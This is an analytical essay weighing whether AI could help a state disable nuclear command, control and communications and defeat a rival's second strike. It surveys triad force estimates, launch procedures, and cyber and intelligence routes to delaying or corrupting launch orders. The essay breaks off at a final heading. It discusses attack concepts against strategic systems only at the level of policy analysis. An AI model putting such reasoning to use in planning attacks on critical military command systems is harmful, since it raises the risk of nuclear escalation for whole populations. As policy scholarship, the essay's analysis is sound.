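# Could AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command, control and communications disable several legs of a triad at once?

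## Nuclear command systems, the triad and what a successful attack would mean

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts, links, people and procedures that a government uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. Most thinking about disarming attacks has concerned how many missiles, submarines and bombers an attacker could destroy before the victim used them. An attack on NC3 might instead leave the missiles undamaged but prevent their launch by stopping valid orders from reaching the crews.

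During the Cold War, the United States ran a programme called Canopy Wing, which combined electronic warfare with information operations to degrade Soviet control over nuclear and conventional forces (Lindsay 2019, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*). Progress in artificial intelligence has revived this idea in a more ambitious form. The question now is whether a state could use AI to disable the command system for several kinds of nuclear forces at once, and whether it could be confident of this before it attacked. The answer depends on how the target arranges its forces and on what counts as success.

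### Why states divide their forces

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after a nuclear attack. If two rivals both have it, a first strike by either would be suicidal. Deterrence therefore depends on how much of a country's force would survive a first strike, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

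States protect that portion in several ways. A silo shields a missile from nearby explosions, but it cannot move, and an attacker knows where it is. A submarine, or a missile on a truck, survives because it is hard to find. A bomber can escape by leaving its base. Land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers are the three legs of a triad. States combine them so that learning to find submarines, for example, does not help an attacker destroy silos. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, list several reasons why nuclear-armed states modernize their arsenals, and think the wish to keep a secure second strike may be the most important.

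The two researchers' estimates for January 2026 show how differently four of these states have gone about it.

| | Land-based missiles | Missile submarines | Nuclear bombers | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400, all in silos | 14, with room for 280 missiles | 65 | 1,770 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 324, in silos and on trucks | 13, with room for 208 missiles | 60 | 1,796 | 4,400 |
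| China | 775 launchers, in silos and on trucks | 6, with room for 72 missiles | 20 | perhaps 34 | 620 |
| Britain | none | 4, with room for 64 missiles | none | 120 | 225 |

The United States keeps most of its deployed warheads, about 970, on submarines. Another 400 are on missiles in silos, one per missile, and about 300 weapons are at bomber bases. The remaining deployed weapons are shorter-range bombs, most or all of them at bases in Europe. The country has no road-mobile missiles. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, in the 80,000 Hours interview he gave alongside Lalwani, attributed this to politics, saying Americans would not accept nuclear weapons being driven around their cities.

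Russia relies more on land-based missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that these carry about 892 deployed warheads, compared with 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. The missiles in silos and on submarines are ready to launch within minutes. Other land-based missiles travel by road, so an attacker targeting this leg would have to hit fixed, hardened silos and also find mobile launchers.

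China's force is changing fastest. About 300 of its 775 launchers are for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and Kristensen and Korda assign only a third of those launchers a nuclear role. The other 475 are for intercontinental missiles, and China has more such launchers than either Russia or the United States. They include 132 mobile launchers and 320 mostly new silos for a single missile type. The US Department of Defense judged in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. But China keeps the great majority of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles, so a Chinese retaliation might begin with soldiers moving warheads, before any launch order.

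Britain's nuclear weapons are carried only by submarines. One of its four is always on patrol, with about 40 warheads aboard. The government plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement in the early 2030s, but the bombs will stay in American custody, so Britain's own deterrent will still have a single leg. An attacker would have only one kind of force to isolate, but British deterrence is built around keeping the patrolling submarine undetected.

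All these numbers are estimates, and they are becoming less reliable. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their deployed forces, expired in February 2026, and Russia had released no data since September 2022. Russia's bombers are especially hard to count because some were reportedly lost in 2025.

### From warning to launch

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, the means of exercising it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls them the "ways" and the "means". The Pentagon lists five functions for the enterprise: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and managing them, which covers training, deployment and maintenance. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’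 Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, warn that these functions look distinct on paper but would blur together in a crisis, as leaders and operators worked under time pressure with conflicting information.

The process starts with a warning from satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground-based radars then track the missile. Russia and the United States both want two independent methods of detection to confirm an attack before they treat it as real, and China appears to be building the same kind of system. According to the US Department of Defense, China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes.

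Officers then have to work out whether the warning reflects a real attack or a sensor fault and, if it is an attack, how many missiles are coming, from where, and towards what. Lindsay points out that leaders also rely on national intelligence and political reporting, which fall outside NC3 proper, to judge the nature and stakes of a crisis. An attacker who wanted to mislead a government could therefore target those sources as well as the warning system.

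The next step is the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the rules for it differ by country. In the United States the president alone can order nuclear use, after as much consultation as time allows. In Russia, Kristensen and colleagues write, an order from President Putin needs a second signature, from either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so a leader who wanted to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads landed, would have a few minutes to decide. A leader prepared to absorb the attack first, or facing a slower crisis, might have days or weeks.

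A decision to use nuclear weapons takes effect only when the forces receive an order they believe is genuine. In the American system, command posts send emergency action messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines, using land lines, undersea cables, aircraft and satellites. These links range from ordinary telephone lines to highly secret systems. Some command posts are fixed, while others move on the ground or fly. One of Russia's roughly 41 land-based missile regiments has no warheads and serves as what analysts believe is a backup transmitter of launch codes.

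The crew must receive the message, authenticate it (check that it comes from someone entitled to send it) and act on it. Crews also report their condition, because a commander has to know which forces remain in order to direct them. The same links carry orders to stop as well as orders to fire, so an attacker who cut them permanently would also remove the victim's means of calling off a war.

US nuclear command, control and communications is commonly said to comprise more than 150 systems, the figure that Lalwani gave to 80,000 Hours. Newer counts are higher. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing note for members of Congress, gave 204 in May of that year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) gave "more than 200" in July. By August the Congressional Research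 Service was citing 250, and its *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the same figure. The Pentagon is very unlikely to have added 46 systems between May and August, so the counts probably differ in what they include. The US Air Force alone owns over 100, according to Shanahan. None of these totals includes the many conventional networks that feed information into the nuclear systems.

The number alone is a poor guide to how safe the system is, because it does not show how many of the 250 must work for an order to get through, or how many share a power supply, a supplier or a piece of software. Two hundred systems that all failed for the same reason would be no safer than one. The count does show that nobody designed the American system as a whole. Cortino and Murphy describe a patchwork that grew over decades, from the radar lines of the 1950s onward, in separate programmes run by separate services.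 That makes it hard to maintain. It may also make it awkward to attack, although the present modernization, which replaces many analog parts with digital ones, could change that.

### Always and never

NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise, whether through accident, madness or theft. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, uses the military terms "positive control" for the first requirement and "negative control" for the second. Positive control is a severe requirement for the American system because it has to function during and after an attack on the country, with some of its parts destroyed.

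The two demands conflict. A state can make retaliation more certain by keeping weapons ready to fire immediately or by allowing more people to release them, but each step makes a mistaken or unauthorized launch more likely. Locking the weapons up and keeping them apart from the people and messages that would set them off makes accidents less likely but, as Lindsay observes, gives an enemy a better chance of destroying or deactivating the weapons in a crisis.

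Governments strike this balance differently, and it can change over time. For decades China favoured "never" by storing its warheads separately from its missiles. It now seems to be moving the other way, as the US Department of Defense reports high-alert drills, near-continuous submarine patrols and work towards launching on early warning. Kristensen and Korda estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that perhaps 34 Chinese warheads are now with operational forces. Russia combines both approaches, keeping long-range missiles on alert and, as far as outside analysts can tell, shorter-range warheads in storage.

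An attacker who targets NC3 is trying to defeat the "always" half of the dilemma by preventing a valid order from producing a launch. But the same systems also support the "never" half, and Lindsay's routes to nuclear escalation include a malfunction, in which a fault in the command system or in the intruder's own code sets off a launch that nobody chose. The victim may also adapt in a dangerous way. A government that comes to doubt its links can restore its confidence by loosening control, for instance by letting forces retaliate without a fresh order, which would make it harder to disarm but more dangerous to other states.

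### Three routes to undermining retaliation

Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways to defeat a second strike. The first is to destroy the victim's nuclear forces. An attack that destroyed all of them, making retaliation impossible, is what strategists call a "splendid first strike", and it would require finding every submarine and mobile launcher. The second is to leave the forces intact but disable the NC3 that connects them to their leaders. The third is to intercept the missiles after the victim launches them. Winter-Levy mentioned that the United States could spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

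An attack on NC3 need not involve computers. A state could bomb a command post or shoot down a satellite, and AI might help it find an airborne or mobile post. AI would help much less against a bunker 700 metres underground, because the attacker already knows where the bunker is and even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy it. When Winter-Levy discussed these possibilities for 80,000 Hours, he considered cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to make a difference to NC3, but also found them the hardest to assess.

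An attacker would probably combine these routes. A state that expected to cut off half of an opponent's missiles from their commanders, destroy most of the rest and shoot down some of the remainder would be practising damage limitation, which means reducing the retaliation without necessarily preventing it. The distinction between the routes still matters because a missile that has been cut off becomes usable again as soon as somebody restores the link, while a destroyed missile is lost permanently.

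### Four meanings of success

People who disagree about whether an attack on NC3 could succeed often have different results in mind. At least four are possible, and some are much harder to achieve than others.

The least demanding form of success is delay, where orders get through late. Its value to the attacker depends on the leg. If warheads are already flying towards a missile field, a delay of half an hour may mean the victim loses every missile in it. The same delay makes almost no difference to a submarine on patrol, which can fire later from wherever it is. Winter-Levy suggested that a delay might give the attacker time to find the submarines and mobile launchers. So delay is useful mainly to a state that already has most of the other capabilities needed to destroy those forces.

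Corrupting information is harder to classify. The links still work, but they carry false information, or leaders stop trusting what they carry. Cortino and Murphy expect that AI could disrupt orders or sensor data, which would cause confusion and slower reactions. That may be right, but a government can be confused without being disabled. Lindsay notes that leaders who realise their systems are under attack might panic and escalate, or might conclude that they are losing and back down. An attacker could not know which reaction it would get, so even an attack that corrupted the information as planned would be a poor sort of success.

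If an attacker isolated every American missile submarine and nothing else, the United States would still have about 700 deployed strategic warheads on the January 2026 estimates, with 400 in silos and 300 at bomber bases. Russia would have about 900 left if it lost all its land-based missiles, its largest leg. These totals are generous because they assume no physical attack on the surviving legs and include bomber weapons that would need loading first. Even so, losing one leg would fall well short of disarming a country with a triad. Britain would lose its whole deterrent if its submarines were isolated, because they carry all its nuclear weapons.

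The phrase "disabling NC3" tends to suggest preventing all retaliation, which is far more demanding than the other results. The attack must succeed against every leg within the same short period, here called joint success, and the effect must last until the attacker has destroyed the isolated forces or the victim has given up. There is very little room for error, because a single American submarine with its 20 missiles carries 80 to 100 warheads at the average loads that Kristensen and Korda estimate. Cutting off orders from the capital also does not guarantee that the forces will hold their fire, since Britain and Russia have both made some provision for retaliating after the loss of their leaders.

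The lesser results can carry equally serious risks. Under its published 2024 deterrence policy, Russia could use nuclear weapons if an adversary acted against important state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The policy does not require that the action succeed against all of those forces or that the adversary use nuclear weapons. A state that aimed only to delay Russia's response could therefore meet the condition.

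### What AI is supposed to contribute

In 2019, before the present generation of AI systems, Lindsay wrote that a cyber operation against NC3 would require long reconnaissance, specialist knowledge of the target systems, testing and rehearsal, and an understanding of how the other side's operators would cope when their equipment failed. He compared it to Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, which took years to prepare against a target he considered easier than a working nuclear deterrent. Much of this preparation is skilled labour, and the argument that AI would help attackers is largely that it could supply such labour faster and in greater quantity.

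One proposed role for AI is finding weaknesses in software. The opportunities to do this grow as NC3 becomes more digital, though Hays sees the move from analog equipment as bringing greater resilience as well as new vulnerabilities. An attacker who finds a weakness must still reach the system that contains it and remain there unnoticed until the moment of use. The defender can also search the same software with similar tools.

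AI could also help combine intelligence from different sources. Satellites, intercepted signals and other sources already produce more data than human analysts can digest, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, and machine learning could pick out faint patterns across them. The usual examples are about finding weapons. AI might narrow the area in which a mobile launcher could be hiding, or connect weak traces of a submarine. Shanahan, a former US Air Force general, considers this especially destabilizing, because a state that feared for its hidden forces might feel pressure to strike first. The same methods could help an attacker work out how an opponent's command system fits together, including which posts matter and which links serve as backups for others.

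The remaining role for AI is planning and coordination. An operation against several legs would consist of many separate actions, each with its own chance of failing, and all of them would have to take effect at nearly the same time. The attackers would have to watch for signs of discovery, judge from incomplete feedback whether each part was working, and adjust the rest. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, might do some of this faster than a human staff. They may not be needed to delay a single order, which would take much less coordination than disabling every leg at once.

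## The view that no state could be confident of success

In the Foreign Affairs essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) argued that AI is unlikely to let any state disarm a major nuclear rival. They were responding to technologists such as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had suggested that advanced AI could give one state complete dominance over the others. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued that no state can dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities, so dominance would require AI to remove the rival's ability to launch a second strike. They discussed the argument at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, published in March 2026.

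Neither the essay nor the interview sets the argument out step by step. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. To prevent retaliation, an attacker must disable or destroy all of the victim's means of retaliating at nearly the same moment, with almost no warning.
2. The victim needs only a small remnant of its forces to do damage that no attacker would accept.
3. The victim can answer improvements in the attacker's technology, often by cheap means.
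4. The attacker cannot rehearse the operation against the real target.
5. The attacker's leaders would have to stake their country on the operation working.

The conclusion is that no state could be confident enough of success to attack.

### The evidence for the premises

The attacks would have to be simultaneous because a victim with warning could fire first. If a state shot down a rival's warning satellites a week before cutting off its submarines, the rival might treat the loss of the satellites as the start of a nuclear war. Some parts of a command system would be hard to hit in the same attack. The essay notes that each major nuclear power has hundreds or thousands of satellites, and that the curvature of the Earth limits the range at which radar can track a flying command post. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide with one another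 underwater.

The premise about surviving warheads is mostly arithmetic. 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview (2026) gives the example of a first strike that is 95% effective. On the January 2026 estimates, such a strike would leave about 90 of Russia's deployed warheads, or about 31 of those in China's stockpile. Winter-Levy said that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, roughly twice the average American load that Kristensen and Korda estimate, but either figure is large enough to support his argument.

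After an attack on NC3, the surviving forces also include any that can fire without a new order. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order the commander to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same situation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. On most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Cutting off the capital during a nuclear strike on a state with such a system could cause the retaliation that the attacker wanted to prevent.

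Winter-Levy and Lalwani give many examples of cheap countermeasures. A state can hang netting over roads, build decoy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may even make military deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

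Nearly all these measures hide weapons, however, and few of them would help an order get through. For NC3, Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention multiple networks, different software on different systems, and the defender's own AI. These measures are sensible, but Lindsay, who also recommends backups and variety, warns that redundancy costs money and burdens the organisations that run it, and that mixing different systems makes the engineering considerably harder. The cheap alternative is to loosen control over launches, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry could lead to accidents.

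There is some evidence that governments respond when they feel threatened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states responding to growing risks by spending more on deterrence. Its examples include America's Golden Dome missile defence plan and President Macron's decision to enlarge the French arsenal. But interceptors and extra warheads don't help an order reach a submarine, so these examples suggest that states will spend more, but are weaker evidence that they will spend it on protecting nuclear communications.

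An attacker would find it hard to rehearse, because testing its malware on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model, and secrecy limits how good the model can be. As for what leaders would risk, Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. She doubted that he would believe it, or act on it if he did. Winter-Levy added that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the years when only America had nuclear weapons. That precedent cannot show how leaders weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation, since the Soviet Union could not retaliate in kind, but it does suggest that political and moral constraints can hold a government back even without that risk.

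### Simple weapons and complicated orders

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reach a similar but more tentative view in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people can. They were responding in part to Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent AI could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

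They doubt this because nuclear weapons are primitive. The first ones contained no computers. Long-range missiles use microprocessors for guidance but could work with 1950s technology. Submarines are scattered across an ocean, and physics limits how much useful information about them can travel through churning seawater. They also point out that the weapons are not connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly.

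This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner's argument about drones, but a much weaker one to an attack on NC3, which would interfere with launch orders rather than the weapons themselves. Goldstein and Salib accept that advanced AI might hack the systems that transmit those orders, and they are unsure whether AGI could nullify deterrence. They think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underestimate how much it could change, and the second most common is to imagine an AI so powerful that nothing is too difficult for it.

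Goldstein and Salib also expect nuclear states to harden their arsenals if AGI seemed about to neutralize them. The United States could spread launch authority beyond the president, whose assassination might otherwise leave a temporary gap. More countries might build dead-hand systems that fire automatically unless somebody cancels the launch at regular intervals. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, risking a nuclear winter that missile defence could not prevent. A country losing the AI race could adopt such measures without catching up first. This is probably the best support for the premise that victims can adapt, though Goldstein and Salib call these strategies extraordinarily dangerous.

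### Why NC3 is harder than an enrichment plant

Lindsay's comparison with Stuxnet applies to the command system itself. Sabotaging an enrichment plant can be worthwhile even if only some of the machines break, but an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state cannot accept partial failure as easily, because the part of the operation that fails may be the part meant to stop a submarine from firing.

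An attacker would also have to do the engineering many times. Lindsay writes that almost every cyber operation needs custom work and a good deal of intelligence about its target, so a tool that succeeds against one network may be useless against the next. In 2019 he thought that monitoring and steering such an intrusion would strain even agencies as experienced as the NSA and the CIA. He also thought that careful monitoring and counterintelligence could give the defender of a complex and valuable target the better odds.

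War would change the target system, because equipment breaks and militaries switch to settings and procedures they have reserved for wartime. An intruder who spent years gaining access to the peacetime system could lose that access soon after fighting begins.

The extra skilled labour that AI could supply would help with the custom engineering, but much less with a wartime setting that the victim has never used where an intruder could see it.

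For these reasons, Lindsay expects any state that risks such an intrusion to want other means of destroying the victim's forces, or a strong deterrent of its own, in case the intrusion fails. This suggests that the likely attackers are other nuclear powers, using cyber operations alongside other weapons. It also means that the danger varies between pairs of rivals. Lindsay considers it worst when a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences faces a stronger nuclear power that is good at cyber attack, such as North Korea facing the United States. The claim that no state could be confident of success is therefore most convincing when the target is the United States, Russia or China.

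### Institutions after a breakthrough

Even if a government acquired an AI system that could, on paper, do everything the operation required, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think it would not be ready to use the system for some time. The armed forces would have to fit the system into large bureaucracies, rewrite their doctrine, find a way to test it, and prepare thousands of steps with little room for error, all without alarming the rival into striking first. Leaders would also have to consider whether the public would see the attack as legitimate. Winter-Levy said that nobody can know how long this would take, and that it would vary greatly between states and leaders.

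*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives this view some support. It says that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities, and that a key obstacle to the American military's adoption of AI is the fear that it may be hard to validate fully in critical systems. The article describes "trust gaps", periods in which a technology works better than its users believe. A state in that position might have the means to disarm a rival and never use them. But the article also describes "hype periods", which come early in a technology's life, when users trust it more than they should. In the months after a breakthrough, the greater danger might therefore be that a state acts rashly.

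Delay also protects the threatened state only if it uses the time to adapt, and bureaucracy slows defenders too. Winter-Levy accepts this, and told 80,000 Hours that the important question is whether AI progress produces an advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. A rival would notice a new missile defence network or an ocean full of sensors. It might not notice a sudden improvement in how the United States processes the intelligence it already collects, or, presumably, a better way of breaking into computers, in which case it would have no reason to hurry.

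The delay may also be shorter for cyber operations than for other kinds of attack. An intelligence agency could adopt a new tool without retraining a fleet, although it would still have to coordinate with the forces that would destroy the isolated weapons. Institutional delay is therefore a good reason to doubt that an attack would come within weeks of a breakthrough, but it gives little reason to think that an attack three years later would fail.

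### What Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede

Victims do not always adapt in time, as the Cold War showed. Winter-Levy said that in some periods from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. He cited research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who think the Soviets were somewhat slow to change their technology and operations. The United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet force. But the Soviet Union left its submarines exposed despite having strong reasons to protect them, and if a state did so again, the attacker might have better tools against the other legs.

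Winter-Levy also concedes that nuclear command systems almost certainly have vulnerabilities to cyber operations, which he finds the most plausible route to NC3. He considers it an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The two authors' case is strong on submarines and bunkers but noticeably weaker on attacks that would disrupt orders.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also allow for very fast AI progress. Lalwani said that it could really change the calculus, and that governments should prepare for it even if they think it improbable. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) bases the opposing case on a large AI lead of this kind. Geist has argued that some of the attacker's problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, but Winter-Levy would not go that far.

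### Impossible success and unknowable success

The claim that an attack could not succeed is different from the claim that the attacker could not know beforehand whether it would, and the premises support the two claims to very different degrees.

| Premise | What it shows if true | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Success is difficult | One shared fault disables several parts together |
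| A remnant is enough | A partial success counts as a failure | The attacker will accept some retaliation, or can intercept it |
| Cheap answers | Success becomes less likely as the victim adapts | The victim notices too late or adapts too slowly |
| No rehearsal | Confidence is unjustified | A model of the target is good enough to replace a rehearsal |
| Leaders must stake the country | A cautious leader holds back, even from an attack that would work | The leader is overconfident, or fears waiting more |

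None of the five shows that success is impossible. Physical facts, such as the opacity of seawater and the depth of the bunkers, come closest to showing it. They limit what an attacker can find and destroy, but no law of physics guarantees that an order will reach its destination.

Some earlier sceptics came closer to claiming that success was impossible. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued, in an article that War on the Rocks later summarised, that there were too few images of mobile launchers to teach an AI system to tell them from commercial trucks, and that even the best AI could not make up for the shortage. Winter-Levy now describes recognising launchers as a task well suited to AI, and notes that China parades many of them through Beijing. Claims about what AI cannot do soon go out of date, but the argument about confidence should last longer because it depends mainly on the secrecy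 of the target and the consequences of being wrong.

This view has a different weakness, which is that a government could be confident of success without good reason. Winter-Levy and Lalwani give good reasons why a careful government would not try to disarm Russia or China completely, but a careless one might try anyway. In one of Lindsay's routes to nuclear war, an attacker overestimates the effect of its cyber operation on the enemy's NC3 and launches a first strike because it expects weak retaliation.

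Preparations for a disarming attack can be dangerous even if the attack is unlikely to succeed. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argued that cyber operations against NC3 during a nuclear crisis can undermine deterrence and make war more likely. In Lindsay's later account, this happens because the operations must stay secret. A state that has broken into its rival's command system cannot threaten the rival by revealing the intrusion, because the rival would then repair the damage. The rival therefore keeps bargaining as if its deterrent were intact, while the intruder bargains as if the deterrent were compromised. Both have reason to stand firm, and the intruder may be wrong about what it has achieved.

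## The view that a large lead in AI could make success possible

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks that nuclear deterrence has lasted because disarming a major rival costs too much, and that a large lead in AI could bring the cost down. On his account, an attacker has to do six things:

1. stop the victim from launching on warning
2. find and destroy its missile submarines
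3. find and destroy its mobile launchers
4. destroy its silos
5. intercept any missiles that survive
6. overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons

He agrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that the attacker must manage all of this at once. But he argues that none of it is physically impossible, and that no state has managed it because the necessary scale was too expensive.

The taboo fits this description badly, because a moral objection does not have a price as a satellite does. Pimpale answers that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. Some leaders might find that easier to accept, but they would still have to consider the danger to their own cities if the strike failed.

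### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralize it. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so every dollar spent on missiles forces the other side to spend ten on defence. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, it would make sense to keep building interceptors. In a disarming strike, the attacker needs interceptors to stop the missiles that its first strike missed.

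The example requires a larger saving than Pimpale's main forecast provides. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold. That would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, mentions savings of "orders of magnitude", but most of its evidence concerns whether AI could achieve the first tenfold cut.

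The victim's costs matter as much as the attacker's. If AI makes the attacker's interceptors cheaper by a factor of *a* and the victim's missiles cheaper by a factor of *b*, the cost ratio changes from 10 to 10 × *b*/*a*, which favours the attacker only when *a* is more than ten times *b*. If the victim gained nothing from AI, it would lose its advantage once the attacker's costs had fallen tenfold, but if it had made its own missiles three times cheaper, the attacker's costs would have to fall thirtyfold. Pimpale writes that the relative gap between the two states matters more than AI's absolute capability.

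However, an attacker might not need to reverse the ratio. Pimpale expects interceptors to stop only a few dozen missiles left over from a first strike, not an intact arsenal. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands on the ground. At the prices in his example, the orbiting ones would cost $1 trillion today, $100 billion after a tenfold saving and $10 billion after a hundredfold one, excluding launch and replacement. A superpower could afford $100 billion over several years, so a tenfold saving might be enough, even though the victim could still add missiles as cheaply as the attacker added interceptors.

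### How much automation could save

Pimpale focuses on aerospace because the attacker would mostly need missiles, satellites and interceptors. He considers aerospace a remarkably white-collar form of manufacturing. A 2021 index of industries' exposure to AI, by the computer scientist Edward Felten and co-authors, placed it in the 70th percentile, about level with real estate. That is weak evidence of how much AI would lower aerospace prices, because an exposure score measures only how far an industry's work overlaps with what AI can do.

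The accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, are more useful. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and sales, legal and administrative work takes another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% is spent on production and launches. If AI did everything except production and launches for free, costs would fall by half at one company and by a little over two-thirds at the other, a twofold or threefold saving. To reach a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut their production and launch costs by two-thirds to four-fifths.

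Pimpale would reply that production costs also include a good deal of engineering. His example is the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. One can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing, and the manufacturer must recover that expense from a small number of sales. He expects even larger savings on military products, whose makers spend heavily on compliance paperwork and staff with security clearances.

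This is plausible for satellites that a state buys by the dozen. It is less convincing for 100,000 interceptors, because mass production would make the design cost per interceptor small even without AI. Most of the cost would then come from materials, fabrication and testing each unit, where automated engineers can save the least. Progress in robotics could reduce some of those costs, but Pimpale's forecast does not rely on it.

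### The role of the command system

Attacks on NC3 play a fairly small part in this scheme. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but he expects AI to find software weaknesses that an attacker could use to cause confusion or delay, or to make leaders doubt their sensor data. He cites Anthropic's AI model Mythos as a demonstration that AI can find such weaknesses.

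The delay would not have to be long. Pimpale calculates that missiles from submarines near the victim's coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a counterstrike. He considers a surprise attack most feasible in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and most missile submarines are in port. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea, and hit everything else before the victim could fire.

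If his argument is right, a state with a large AI lead might defeat a triad by destroying most of it. The argument gives much less support to the idea that such a state could cut off every leg by attacking the systems that carry orders. Without the satellites and interceptors, the victim would still have most of its forces after a few minutes of confusion.

### A large lead without certainty

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay first published on Substack, makes even bolder assumptions about AI, with the United States automating its military research and jumping years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. It concludes that a large enough lead would probably make a disarming first strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

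A nuclear command system is hard to disable completely, partly because it has so many people and links. The attacker would have to destroy the main command posts and satellites and sabotage any arrangements for automatic retaliation. According to the essay, even a huge assassination campaign combined with an internet shutdown would not stop an order from getting out through hardened satellites or an airborne command post. The essay describes a pause of minutes or hours as more realistic. That would give the attacker more time to hunt for the remaining weapons, so its attacks on the different legs would not have to coincide so exactly.

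The essay is also more doubtful than Pimpale about interceptors. A state cannot know where its rival will launch from, so it has to spread them around the planet, and most will be in the wrong place when needed. The essay estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 in orbit to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. On that figure, Pimpale's 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one area, but far fewer of the faster-burning missiles that a major power might have. That could be enough for his few dozen survivors, with little or no margin. Interceptors also cannot stop a nuclear torpedo, a stealth bomber or a bomb smuggled into the country.

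Even so, the essay says the two methods might work together, with a first strike destroying most of the weapons and the interceptors stopping the rest. It calls success against China unlikely because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a far larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay describes it as more vulnerable in the long run, although more to economic and political collapse than to a sudden attack. It predicts that the smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

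This ranking puts China in a safer position than Russia, whose stockpile is about seven times as large. That makes sense if nuclear weapons mainly give a state more time, as the essay argues, because the extra time helps only a state that can use it to develop new defences. But the ranking may underrate Russia, which could buy AI services or download models from abroad. The essay also notes that Chinese help would change Russia's position.

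### Windows of vulnerability

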